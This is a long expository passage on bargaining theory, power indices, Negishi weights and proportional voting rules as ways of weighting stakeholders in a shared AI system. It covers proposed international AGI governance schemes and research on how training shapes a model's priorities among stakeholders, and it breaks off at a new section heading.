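Some philosophers think justice is a kind of bargain. On this view, known as *justice as mutual advantage*, the rules of justice are terms that self-interested people can all benefit from following. David Gauthier developed it in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). With two parties, his bargaining rule normally gives the same result as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. He also required the bargain to start from a point that excludes whatever a party could take by coercion, so he was not defending threat advantage in general.

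The view gives people a reason to keep to the rules, since everyone does better with them than without them. It also has some support from the philosopher Brian Skyrms's simulations of how bargaining habits could evolve. In one, agents meet in pairs and each claims a third, a half or two thirds of some good. Both get what they claim if the claims add up to no more than the whole, and otherwise they get nothing. Strategies that earn more become more common. In a repeat of this simulation reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of 200 random starting populations ended with everyone claiming half. When agents were somewhat more likely to meet others of their own type, all the populations did. But the agents are all equally strong, so the simulation suggests how equals might come to share equally, not what would happen between South and Isle.

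The political philosopher Brian Barry criticised the view in *Theories of Justice* (1989) for turning bargaining strength into moral entitlement. He contrasted it with justice as impartiality, which requires people to defend the terms to one another without appealing to their strength. Gauthier's ban on coercion answers part of this criticism, but his rule still entitles a party to only a small share if it has little to offer.

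People who use bargaining theory also have to make moral judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no known solution meets every condition that people find plausible. Anyone who picks one rule as the just one has therefore decided which conditions matter less, and self-interest alone can't settle that.

### People with nothing to bargain with

The most common objection to justice as mutual advantage is that, if justice consists of mutually beneficial terms, it seems to owe nothing to people who can contribute nothing. Sugden, an economist who has worked in this tradition, reports that the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf calls these people the vulnerable and defines them as those who cannot, through their own efforts, add to what a society gains by cooperating.

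Vanderschraaf resists this conclusion in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011) and later work, where he models a society in which helping the vulnerable is a stable convention. For instance, people who can contribute might keep helping if others would stop cooperating with anyone who refused. Sugden replies in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerability Objection* that such a convention is not mutually advantageous. He applies the theory of the philosopher David Hume, under which the convention creates duties of humanity but not of justice.

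Even if Vanderschraaf is right, his model shows only that a society of this kind can protect the vulnerable, without guaranteeing that it will. Research on how norms evolve has found that almost any norm, including one of neglect, can become stable if enough people punish those who break it. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* treats the lack of any guarantee as a separate objection, which a proof of possibility does not answer.

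Animals and future people are in an even weaker position than the very poor. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, observe that much moral progress came from mistreated groups who protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Companies could design digital minds that never complain, and people who never come to exist can't object to not existing. If power sets the weights, all of these groups have zero weight and benefit only if someone with power cares about them.

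That may sometimes be enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that a minority who care about digital minds could bargain for those minds to be treated better if the majority had to give up little. How much the powerless get this way also depends on how widely the others share power, as Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues. A *moral public good* is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but that few would pay for alone.

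Suppose that people with no power live downstream of South's project. North, South and Isle each value a unit spent on protecting these people at 0.4 of a unit spent on their own project, so no region would spend units on protection by itself. If each region controls a third of the 100 units, all three gain by agreeing to spend everything on protection, because each gets the equivalent of 40 units instead of 33. But if they control 25, 70 and 5 units, South would lose from this deal, and the most that all three could agree to spend on protection is 25 units.

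In Forethought's example, each of a million people owns a galaxy and values a private project a thousand times as much as a good that everyone wants. If they all switch to the common good, each gets a thousand times as much value as before. A single owner of all the galaxies would never switch. Such agreements are hard to make voluntarily because everyone would rather let the others contribute, and Forethought relies mainly on taxation by governments that answer to many people. The result also depends on what people want. Some might spend a fixed share of their wealth on moral aims no matter how much more that spending could achieve, and the aims they share could be cruel.

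### Compromise and extortion

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that trade between groups with different values is the most likely way to reach a future close to the best possible. In one of their examples, most people want a comfortable and fairly conventional society, while a smaller group wants to create as much well-being as it can. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other galaxies within reach, both get nearly everything they want. Such bargains are harder to find when both groups always want more resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that majorities may ban what minorities value most, and that if only a few people hold power, there may be nobody to bargain for the best moral views.

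Their greatest worry about bargaining is extortion. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he gives in, he loses the resources, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, the world is worse by his standards than if Alice had never existed, whereas an ordinary trade with her would make it better.

Rules that reward power usually fail to distinguish the two cases, because the ability to do harm also improves a party's bargaining position. Suppose the regions use Nash's rule with outside options of 10 for North, 28 for South and 2 for Isle, which gives them 30, 48 and 22. South then threatens to spend one unit on wrecking North's separate system if the talks fail. The outside options become 0, 27 and 2, and the division becomes about 24, 51 and 26. South gains nearly 3 units and North loses more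 than 6, although South has contributed nothing new. Isle also gains, because the threat weakens North's bargaining position.

Builders could follow Gauthier and calculate outside options as if nobody could coerce anyone. This removes the reward for threats within the rule, but a party that can do harm may reject the result. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that all groups would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented extortion, or that such a system would last. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who make them. If bad outcomes matter more than good ones, even a few threats carried out could cancel most of the benefits of trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth and that little public research exists, partly because writing about threats may encourage them.

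### Negishi weights

For decades, climate economists have used weights that favour the rich. Several of their models, including William Nordhaus's RICE model, divide the world into regions and compute the policy that maximises a weighted sum of utilities. The models assume that an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. With equal weights, the best policy would therefore be to move income from rich regions to poor ones until incomes were equal. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, explains how modellers prevent this. They run the model without transfers to work out how much utility an extra dollar adds in each region, then give each region a weight inversely proportional to that amount and run the model again. Takashi Negishi had shown that a competitive market maximises a sum of utilities weighted in this way.

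For example, suppose one person lives in a rich region and another in a poor one, and utility is the logarithm of income, so that equal percentage gains in income do equal good.

| | Rich region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Relative utility of an extra dollar | 1 | 10 |
| Negishi weight | 10 | 1 |
| Weighted value of an extra dollar | 10 | 10 |

Negishi weights cancel the poor person's greater need, so transferring a dollar from the rich person to the poor one produces no benefit in the model. They also affect the model's results for other policies. Suppose a carbon price costs the rich person $60 and saves the poor person $50 in climate damage. With equal weights, the gain is about eight times the loss, but with Negishi weights the loss is greater and the policy counts as a net harm.

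Wealth is only one kind of power, but these weights build an existing distribution into the objective, as power weights do. The modeller Alan Manne described them as each region's "dollar voting rights", which is close to voting by investment.

Modellers have defended the weights mainly on practical grounds. Stanton quotes Keller and colleagues, who accept that large flows of capital to poor regions would greatly improve welfare, but argue that without the weights the far larger problem of underdevelopment would overshadow climate change. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, reports that Nordhaus defends them differently, treating the maximisation as a way to simulate markets. Nordhaus writes that if the existing distribution is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic" and has no compelling moral force.

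Nordhaus's defence works only if nobody treats the result as advice, and Stanton objects that people do. Policymakers see a policy labelled optimal, and most have probably never heard of the weights behind it. Stanton also finds the models inconsistent, because they count a dollar as worth less to a richer future generation but not to a richer region. The appeal to realism is selective too, since the same models often recommend emissions cuts that today's technology can't achieve.

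Lang used RICE to estimate how much the weights matter. With equal weights per person and no transfers between regions, the best uniform carbon price for 2025 is about 15% higher than with Negishi weights. If prices can differ between regions, total emissions are 21% lower. Africa accounts for most of the rise in the uniform price, because extra warming does the most damage there and its population is growing fastest. Equal weights would instead lower the price if poorer countries preferred a lower one than richer countries did.

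Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Stanton's article argues that even where nobody can redistribute income, good policy gives each person's utility equal weight. Policymakers can do this with Lang's method, by treating the political obstacle to transfers as a limit on the available options and choosing the weights separately, on ethical grounds.

Builders of a shared AI system could treat power in the same way. In Tomasik's example, the ecologists would refuse the result of equal weights because they could expect 80 from fighting. If the builders keep the equal weights but require at least 80 for the ecologists, the welfarists get 44.7, compared with 33.3 under Nash's rule. The builders might have to offer the ecologists slightly more than 80, since exactly 80 would give the ecologists no reason to prefer peace. If part of that 80 came from a threat to do harm, this minimum would still reward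 the threat.

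## Stated weights and actual influence

A party that negotiates a weight of 10% may get more or less than 10% of the influence. Under a weighted sum, Isle received none of the 100 units despite its 10% weight. Voting on what the shared system should do can produce an equally wide gap, because votes matter only if they can change the result. A party with a bare majority can decide everything alone. A small party can also have as much influence as a large one if its votes are enough to complete a majority.

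### The Banzhaf index

Game theorists measure this kind of influence with a *power index*. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) gives the example of a company's shareholders, whose votes depend on how many shares they own. The number of votes a shareholder has does not directly measure their voting power. To calculate the *Banzhaf index*, we list every coalition with enough votes to pass a proposal. For each party, we then count the coalitions where it is decisive, meaning that they would fail without it. A party's index is its count divided by the sum of all parties' counts.

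Suppose party A has 52 votes and B, C and D have 16 each. Under simple majority, A can pass any proposal alone, and the other three can't pass one without A because they have only 48 votes together, so A's index is 100% and the others' is zero. If a proposal needs two thirds of the votes, A needs the support of at least one other party.

| Winning coalitions | Votes | Decisive parties |
|---|---|---|
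| A and B | 68 | A and B |
| A and C | 68 | A and C |
| A and D | 68 | A and D |
| A and any two others (three coalitions) | 84 | A |
| All four | 100 | A |

A is decisive in all seven winning coalitions, and B, C and D are decisive in one each. That makes ten decisive positions in total, so A has 70% of the influence and the others have 10% each, although everyone has the same number of votes as before.

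If the three regions vote by population, with 60 votes for North, 30 for South and 10 for Isle, North decides everything under simple majority. Under a two-thirds threshold, North needs either South or Isle, and the index is 60% for North and 20% for each of the others, even though South has 20 more votes than Isle. If people then moved until North had 45 votes, South 46 and Isle 9, any two regions would form a simple majority, and Isle would have a third of the influence with 9% of the votes. *Heuristic and exact solutions to the inverse power index problem* (2012) describes the effect of votes on influence as nonlinear and even discontinuous. With three parties, the index can take only four patterns: one party has everything, two share it equally, all three share it equally, or they divide it 60/20/20.

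Votes are a better guide to influence when there are many parties and none is large. According to *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index* (2018), vote shares and influence roughly agree under simple majority if the effective number of parties is high. The effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. It is 100 for a hundred equal parties, but only about 2.9 for A, B, C and D.

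The main alternative is the *Shapley-Shubik index*, which applies the Shapley value to voting. According to *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019), the two indices differ because Banzhaf treats every combination of parties as equally likely, while Shapley-Shubik treats every order in which they could join as equally likely. With the two-thirds threshold, the Shapley-Shubik index gives A 75% and the others about 8% each. Neither index accounts for what the parties want. If B nearly always agrees with A, for instance, B will usually get the outcome it wants however few votes it has.

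### Votes for unequal populations

Lionel Penrose worked out an early version of the Banzhaf index in 1946, when governments were designing the United Nations. He wanted every citizen to have the same influence on an assembly in which each country casts its votes as a block. A citizen's vote changes the outcome in such an assembly only if it tips the national result and the country's delegate can tip the assembly.

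*On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2012) explains the first of these chances. If n people vote yes or no as though each tossed a coin, the chance that one person's vote settles the result is about √(2/(πn)). This chance is half as large in a country with four times the population, so the larger country's delegate needs twice the influence of the smaller one's to give citizens of both countries equal influence. This is *Penrose's square-root rule*, and in 2012 the votes in the Council of the European Union roughly followed it. Germany had 16.3% of the population and 8.4% of the votes, while Malta had 0.1% and 0.8%.

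For North, South and Isle, the rule gives about 47, 33 and 19 percent of the votes. But any two regions then form a simple majority, so each has a third of the influence. The approximation needs more than three constituencies. The coin-toss assumption is also wrong here, because everyone in a region wants the same project. Kurz and colleagues show that when opinions differ much more between constituencies than within them, a delegate's influence should rise in direct proportion to population. The closest the Banzhaf index can come to 60/30/10 is 60/20/20, which the regions would get if votes were allocated by population and decisions required a two-thirds majority.

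### An international project with 52% for the United States

These calculations are directly relevant to proposals for states to build advanced AI together. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill set out a detailed proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. The project would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Its members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without approval.

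The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Votes would follow equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders would share 15%, and countries "in good standing", meaning those that refrain from training frontier models, would get 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

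Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as what values to train into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. MacAskill gives the United States a majority because it dominates AI and would probably dominate any realistic alternative. The United States could then make ordinary decisions quickly, while its partners would constrain it on major ones. He admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, and he expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

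The table shows the Banzhaf index, assuming that every share carries a vote, each of the four groups votes as a block, and the founders' separate condition does not apply.

| Group | Share of equity | Influence under simple majority | Influence under two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 100% | 60% |
| Eight other founders | 15% | 0% | 20% |
| Buyers of the remaining shares | 23% | 0% | 20% |
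| Countries in good standing | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The countries in good standing gain no influence even from the higher threshold. Their 10% brings the American total to only 62%, and either of the other groups can take the United States past two thirds without them. They could occasionally decide a vote if the groups split, but their equity would still be worth more to them as income than for control.

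Non-voting shares could also let the United States meet the two-thirds threshold alone. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would own 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, which would be enough unless the rules counted two thirds of all equity. The only remaining constraint would then be the founders' condition, which requires the consent of at least five of the other eight. The Banzhaf index would be about 25% for the United States and 9% for each of the others, and the Shapley-Shubik index 44% and 7%. This large difference is a reason not to rely on either index alone. The blocking rights are easier to interpret, since the United States could stop any major decision by itself, while it would take four of the other founders to do so. The draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note omits the founders' condition, so under that text the other founders could lose their ability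 to block decisions.

Some of the partners' influence would not depend on votes. Each founder would hold an encrypted part of the finished model, nobody could unlock the model without two thirds of the founders, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. MacAskill includes these measures in case the United States tries to take over the project after it has built AGI.

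### How Intelsat voted

The proposal draws on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, recounts how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964. Votes depended on expected use of the satellites, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, which helped the United States because of its traffic with places such as Hawaii and Guam. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and limits on new members' votes ensured that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

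On ordinary questions, the United States had all the formal influence. Fourteen kinds of important decision, however, needed its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The votes of the three non-European allies were then enough without any from Europe. European governments acting together could therefore delay a contract for two months but could not stop it, even though their share of the votes had not changed.

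They accepted these terms because they could not build a rival system with the technology they had. In return they got access to the technology, a say in running the system, and a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%. Each governor's votes still matched the part of a member's investment share that came from using the satellites for services such as public telecommunications, according to the treaty text published by Japan's space agency, JAXA. A 40% share of the votes is enough to block any proposal that needs two thirds.

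Intelsat's members took most of their early decisions unanimously, but they may still have had unequal influence. A member that expects to lose a vote has good reason to settle beforehand for whatever concessions it can get, and the decision is then recorded as unanimous. The United States may also have often chosen not to use its majority, since it wanted the project partly to win friends during the Cold War. A power index cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it measures only what the voting rules allow.

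America's allies would have a stronger position in an AGI project than they had in satellites. Forethought points out that the United States barely needed their technology for satellites but depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for advanced chips. The Netherlands might therefore gain more by threatening to withhold its machines than by using its part of a 15% vote. Taiwan has similar leverage but would not be a founder.

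### Selling shares to the world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate these companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom argues that this could begin sooner than a treaty-based project because it relies on existing corporate law and private money. Foreign investors would also have less reason to support a rival project, and influential shareholders at home would have a reason to oppose seizure.

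In response to the charge that the model favours the rich, Bostrom compares it with a project owned by the United States alone. That project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. Even if every American had an equal stake, its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership is slightly less unequal, at 0.90 to 0.92. Under the model, people in poor countries would each have very little influence, though governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf.

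The comparison is reasonable for profits but weaker for control. In one version of the model, different classes of share carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, and founders or countries that accept certain rules on AI could hold the shares with more votes. Suppose a company issues 999,000 shares with one vote each and 1,000 shares with 1,000 votes each. Whoever owns the second group has a majority of the votes with 0.1% of the shares, and the other owners have a Banzhaf index of zero. The Gini coefficient of share ownership would not measure this difference in voting power. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and thinks that both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread.

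A cap on each country's holdings (Bostrom mentions 20%) would stop one foreign government from buying control, but it would not limit the host government, which could forbid a product or halt development without owning any shares. Other countries might therefore prefer a project like Intelsat, where they would at least have a formal part in such decisions. Bostrom adds that they might find such a project more legitimate and pay less tax to the host country.

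### Measuring influence over a model's answers

When a company trains a public model, there is usually no vote to analyse, so influence has to show in what the model does. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose a formal way to look for it. They treat an AI system as a function

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

where X is a request, each P is what one stakeholder has said it wants from the system, and Y is the answer. In their example, X is a school student's question about what to study, and the stakeholders include education authorities, parents' associations and universities that each want a prominent mention. They leave out the company that controls the system, because it decides what f is.

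This lets them apply conditions from voting theory. *Participation* requires that no stakeholder get an answer it likes less because it stated its preferences. *Unanimity* requires the system not to choose an answer if another available one is better for every stakeholder, and Pareto optimality is a stricter version. No large model will meet these conditions every time, so Bachmann and colleagues would measure how often it does. To test participation, evaluators would run the system on many requests, with and without one stakeholder's input, and count the cases where the input did not hurt that stakeholder. They could also compare the usual answer with one that ignores every stakeholder's input. If all the stakeholders prefer the second answer, the system has violated unanimity.

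These tests can detect input that backfires, but a system can score high on them even if its stakeholders have very unequal influence. A system that ignored all its stakeholders would pass the participation test, because stating a preference would never change its answer. A system that always gave one stakeholder its favourite answer would pass all three tests, provided that stakeholder was never indifferent between answers. A party with 52% of the votes is in that position under simple majority.

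Bachmann and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that a system can treat everyone equally by ignoring them all, and they discuss a condition that a group making up a given share of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least that share of decisions. Their framework has no single index of influence, and they ran no experiments. Evaluators could measure something closer to the Banzhaf index by changing one stakeholder's stated preferences, keeping the request fixed, and recording how often the answer changes across many combinations of the others' preferences. Because models can answer the same question differently each time, evaluators would have to repeat each run and check that the change exceeded the normal variation.

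### Priorities that come from training

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) shows that training can change whose interests a model puts first without anyone stating a weight. Park compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model trained only to predict text, with the version that Meta had trained further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Both ranked five groups 50 times for each of eight business decisions. In one, a firm had to reduce its costs. Shareholders asked for aggressive cuts, employees for no layoffs, customers for the same quality of service, local communities for no job losses, and sustainability advocates for no cuts to sustainability programmes.

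| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Shareholders' average rank | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| Customers' average rank | 2.88 | 1.88 |
| Distance from equal weights | 0.316 | 0.300 |

For the last row, Park gave each group five points for first place down to one for last, converted the average points into weights that add up to one, and summed each weight's distance from one fifth. A model that produced the same ranking every time would score 0.4 on this measure. The further training therefore replaced one strong order of priority with another and hardly made the groups more equal. A firm that used the second model without testing it would have adopted a preference for customers without its managers ever discussing it.

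Park also tested whether circumstances could change a model's advice. Each of 20 other business scenarios offered a more cautious or considerate option, such as halting food production to find a source of contamination, and one that served the firm's immediate interests. Park then added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis. The base model switched in 20 of the 30 cases where it had first favoured the cautious option, compared with 5 of 57 for the instruction-tuned version. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini switched in 15 of 60 cases and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in one.

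Park concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem, because the company that trains a model limits what its customers can get it to recommend. The results support a narrower claim, since the prompts were deliberately simple and described a difficult situation without telling the model which option to prefer. A direct instruction might have worked. Some resistance is also desirable. Neither commercial model switched in the scenarios about honesty or physical safety, which protects people who would eat the contaminated food and had no part in writing the prompt.

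Park also did not ask the models to follow a set of weights. The experiment therefore does not show whether a model instructed to weight North, South and Isle at 60, 30 and 10 would base its decisions on those numbers or on the priorities it acquired in training.

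## Proportional rules

A party can hold 10% of the votes, or 10% of the weight in a sum, and still get nothing. Proportional rules prevent this by giving each constituency a share of the outcome that matches its size or some other agreed weight. What the constituencies share depends on the decision. If a system can do only one thing at a time, they can share *probability*, so that each has some chance of getting its way. If the system has a budget, they can share *resources*. If a company is drawing up a list of principles for its model, they can share the *places* on the list.

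### Sharing probability and resources

*Random dictatorship* divides the chance of deciding among the parties. The system picks one member of the population at random and does what that person likes best. With 60 people in North, 30 in South and 10 in Isle, North's project has a 60% chance of getting all 100 units, South's 30% and Isle's 10%. Builders who prefer to weight the regions by power can set the chances at 25%, 70% and 5% instead.

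The weighted Nash product does the same for resources. With population weights, it selects the division that maximises

(North's utility)^0.6 × (South's utility)^0.3 × (Isle's utility)^0.1

This is the formula from bargaining theory, except that utility is measured from zero instead of from each party's outside option. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the weighted sum of the logarithms of the utilities. Giving North one more unit adds 0.6 divided by North's current units to this sum, and giving Isle one more adds 0.1 divided by Isle's. The sum is largest when these amounts are equal, so each region receives units in proportion to its weight.

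| Rule | Weights by population (North, South, Isle) | Weights by power (North, South, Isle) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 100, 0, 0 | 0, 100, 0 |
| Random dictatorship, average units | 60, 30, 10 | 25, 70, 5 |
| Nash product | 60, 30, 10 | 25, 70, 5 |

The choice of rule and the choice of weights are therefore separate. A proportional rule with power weights leaves Isle with five units, and population weights don't help Isle if the rule is a sum. People who argue for "proportionality" still need to say what the shares should be proportional to.

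As in bargaining, changing the scale of a party's utility doesn't change the Nash division, so the parties only have to agree on what counts as zero. The drawback is that the division also stays the same when a unit does more good for one party than for another. If every unit did ten times as much good in Isle as elsewhere, Isle would still get ten units.

*Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) points out that dividing a budget and drawing lots are mathematically equivalent, but this holds only if the parties don't mind risk. If Isle's utility is the square root of the number of units it receives, ten units for certain are worth about 3.2 to it, while a 10% chance of 100 units is worth 1. A cautious party should therefore prefer division when the system can divide what it has.

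### A project that suits everyone fairly well

The regions could also have a fourth project, a weather service worth 0.75 per unit of effort to each of them. Each region would still like its own project best, so random dictatorship would never select the weather service. But if all 100 units went to it, each region would get 75.

| Rule | North | South | Isle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship, by population | 60 | 30 | 10 |
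| Random dictatorship, by power | 25 | 70 | 5 |
| Nash product, either weights | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Random dictatorship leaves all three regions worse off, including the one that wins most of the draws. All three would have agreed beforehand to cancel the draw, though the winner has no reason to complain once it is over.

The Nash product gives everything to the weather service because it compares percentage changes. If each region starts with a utility of 75, moving one unit to North's own project would raise North's utility by a third of 1% and lower the other two regions' by 1% each. With a weight of 0.6 for North and 0.4 for the other two combined, the weighted loss is twice the weighted gain. The weather service keeps all 100 units unless one region's weight is above 0.75, so in this example the parties gain nothing by fighting over weights below that level.

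A weighted sum would also select the weather service, which scores 75 against 60 for North's project or 70 for South's. But the two rules would differ if the service were worth only 0.65 per unit. A sum with power weights would then put all 100 units into South's project. The Nash product would put about 14 units there and 86 into the service, leaving South with 70 and the other two parties with about 56 each.

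Brandl and colleagues worked out the argument for cases where people contribute money voluntarily. Italian taxpayers can direct 0.5% of their income tax to one organisation, and in 2017 more than 10 million of them directed over €300 million. This is random dictatorship applied to money, since each person's share goes to their favourite. Many taxpayers would probably be happy with any of several organisations, and a system that let them list all of these could find causes that more people support. The researchers use the Nash product, with each person's contribution as the exponent on their utility. They prove that the total can always be split so that each person's money goes only to projects they find acceptable, and that anyone who adds a euro raises spending on projects they find acceptable by at least a euro.

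A stricter guarantee would direct each person's money only to that person's *favourite* projects. No rule can combine this with Pareto optimality, and the weather service example shows why. The weaker guarantee is limited because it counts any project with a utility above zero as "acceptable", even one of almost no value to Isle.

The parties can reach the Nash division without a central calculation and without telling one another how much they value each project. Each party repeatedly reallocates its own share among the projects in proportion to the utility it currently gets from each. If the three regions are weighted by population and start with 25 units in each of the four projects, the weather service has 43 units after one round and 57 after two, and keeps rising towards 100.

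### The core

Economists test whether a division is proportional by checking whether it is in the *core*. In bargaining, the core excludes any division that a subgroup could improve on by leaving with whatever it could obtain on its own. Here, we imagine that any group may leave with a share of the budget that matches its weight. The core is then a standard of fairness rather than a prediction about who will leave, since the group might not really be able to do so. A division is in the core if no group could use its share to make at least one of its members better off and none worse off.

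Giving all 100 units to North fails the test, because South could do better by spending its own 30 units on its own project. If only the three regional projects are available, dividing the units 60, 30 and 10 passes. Once the weather service is available, that division fails, because all three regions together could do better. Spending everything on the weather service passes, because North could get only 60 from its own 60 units, and North and South could average at most 67.5 from their combined 90 units.

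When the parties can divide the budget freely, the division with the highest Nash product is always in the core. For any other division, the weighted average of the ratios of each party's utility there to its utility under the Nash division cannot exceed 1, because otherwise a small step towards that other division would increase the product. Suppose that South and Isle, with 40% of the weight, could use 40% of the budget to make one of them better off than under the Nash division and neither worse off. If they spent the whole budget in the same way, each would have at least 2.5 times its utility under the Nash division, and one would have more. Their part of the weighted average alone would then exceed 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, which is impossible.

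The proof assumes that a project can absorb any amount of money. Goel, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election*, show that the result can fail when projects are capped. Suppose three people have three units to spend on five projects, each of which can absorb one unit. The first person likes A and B, the second likes A and C, and the third likes D and E. Maximising the Nash product funds A and D in full and splits the last unit equally between B, C and E, so everyone gets 4/3. But the first two people have a claim to two units between them, which would fund A in full and B and C by half, giving them 1.5 each. They lose out because A already benefits them both, so maximising the product puts most of the remaining money into the third person's projects. Goel and colleagues correct this by counting a popular, fully funded project at a discount, and prove that under a mild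 condition suitable discounts exist and lead to a division in the core.

### Places on a list

Principles are harder to divide than money, because each one is either on the list or not. Suppose the 100 residents of the three regions choose ten principles for their shared system. Each person may approve any number of proposals, and everyone approves all of their own region's proposals and no others. If the ten proposals with the most approvals win, all ten will come from North, because it has the most residents.

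The *quota* is the number of people per place, here 100/10 = 10. *Justified representation* requires that if a quota of people all approve a proposal that failed, at least one of them must approve something on the list. Isle has exactly ten residents, so it gets a principle. The condition is weak enough that eight principles for North and one each for South and Isle would satisfy it, even though South has three quotas of people. *Extended justified representation* requires more for larger groups. For example, if three quotas of people agree on three proposals, at least one of them must approve three principles on the list. This gives North six principles, South three and Isle one. Both conditions guarantee something to only one member of the group, which does little for the others if their views differ on everything else.

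The core gives stronger protection. A list is in the core if no group could fill its own share of the places with a set of proposals that every member prefers to the current list. Researchers had asked since 2017 whether such a list always exists. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, September 2026) proved that it does and gave an efficient algorithm for finding one.

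In the proof, each voter has one token. Voters can pay only for listed principles they approve, and must keep a reserve at least as large as their biggest payment. No principle may collect more than a quota of tokens, and the supporters of a failed proposal must have less than a quota in reserve between them. With six principles for North, each northerner can pay a seventh of a token for each and keep a seventh. The 60 northerners then have about 8.6 tokens in reserve, which is less than the quota of ten. South's reserve is 7.5 and Isle's is 5. If South had only one principle, each southerner would have to keep at least half a token, and their combined reserve of at least 15 tokens would be enough for another principle.

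Any list with such payments is in the core. Suppose every member of a group prefers a different list. Each member's total is the sum of their current payments for the approved principles on both lists and their reserve for each approved principle that is new. Each member approves more principles on the new list than on the old one, and a reserve is at least as large as any payment, so each member's total is at least one token. But the group's amounts for any one principle add up to at most a quota, and to less than a quota if the principle is new. The group therefore has too few members to claim as many places as the new list has.

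A company could publish the payments with its list so that outsiders could confirm that no group had a justified complaint. But the theorem is a limited guide to writing a model's rules, because it measures people's satisfaction by counting the principles they approve, so a rule about tone counts as much as a rule about weapons. It also assumes that any set of principles is compatible, while real proposals may contradict each other. The number of places also matters a great deal to small groups. On a list of five, the quota is 20 and Isle has no claim to a place.

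### Equal voice or better outcomes

Isle might object to the weather service, despite gaining from it, because the system would never carry out the project that Isle wants most. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) address this objection in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*. They call the probability that a system does what a party likes best that party's *decision share*, and argue that every party should control an equal part of the total probability, which it can use only for its favourites. They then define a *procedural core*, in which no group could use its part of the probability to increase one member's decision share without reducing another's.

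The procedural core can conflict with the utility-based core. In one example, the first person values option A at 1 and option B at 0.99, while the second values A at 0 and B at 1. The table compares the Nash product with equal decision shares.

| Policy | First person's utility | Second person's utility | First person's decision share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product: always B | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
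| Equal voice: A or B with equal chances | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first policy is outside the procedural core, because the first person could use half of the probability to get A half of the time. But under equal voice, the second person loses half a point and the first person gains only 0.005. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they treat representation as valuable in itself. They describe two children who rank the seats in a car. If one always gets a good second choice while the other alternates between the front seat and the worst seat, their average satisfaction may be the same, but only one of them ever sits in front.

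They also cite a woman who left traffic court angry because nobody had listened to her evidence, even though the judge had dismissed her case. This supports giving people a hearing, but it is weaker evidence for giving each party a fixed share of the decisions. She wanted the judge to consider her argument, and a system can consider Isle's wishes and still choose the weather service.

In 7,776 simulated cases, equal voice achieved on average 97% of the highest possible total utility. In a case based on 50 real people's rankings of four options, it achieved 90%. The loss of utility depends on how good the available compromises are. If the weather service is an option, equal voice for each resident would give the average person 46 units of utility instead of 75.

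### Answers in proportion to their supporters

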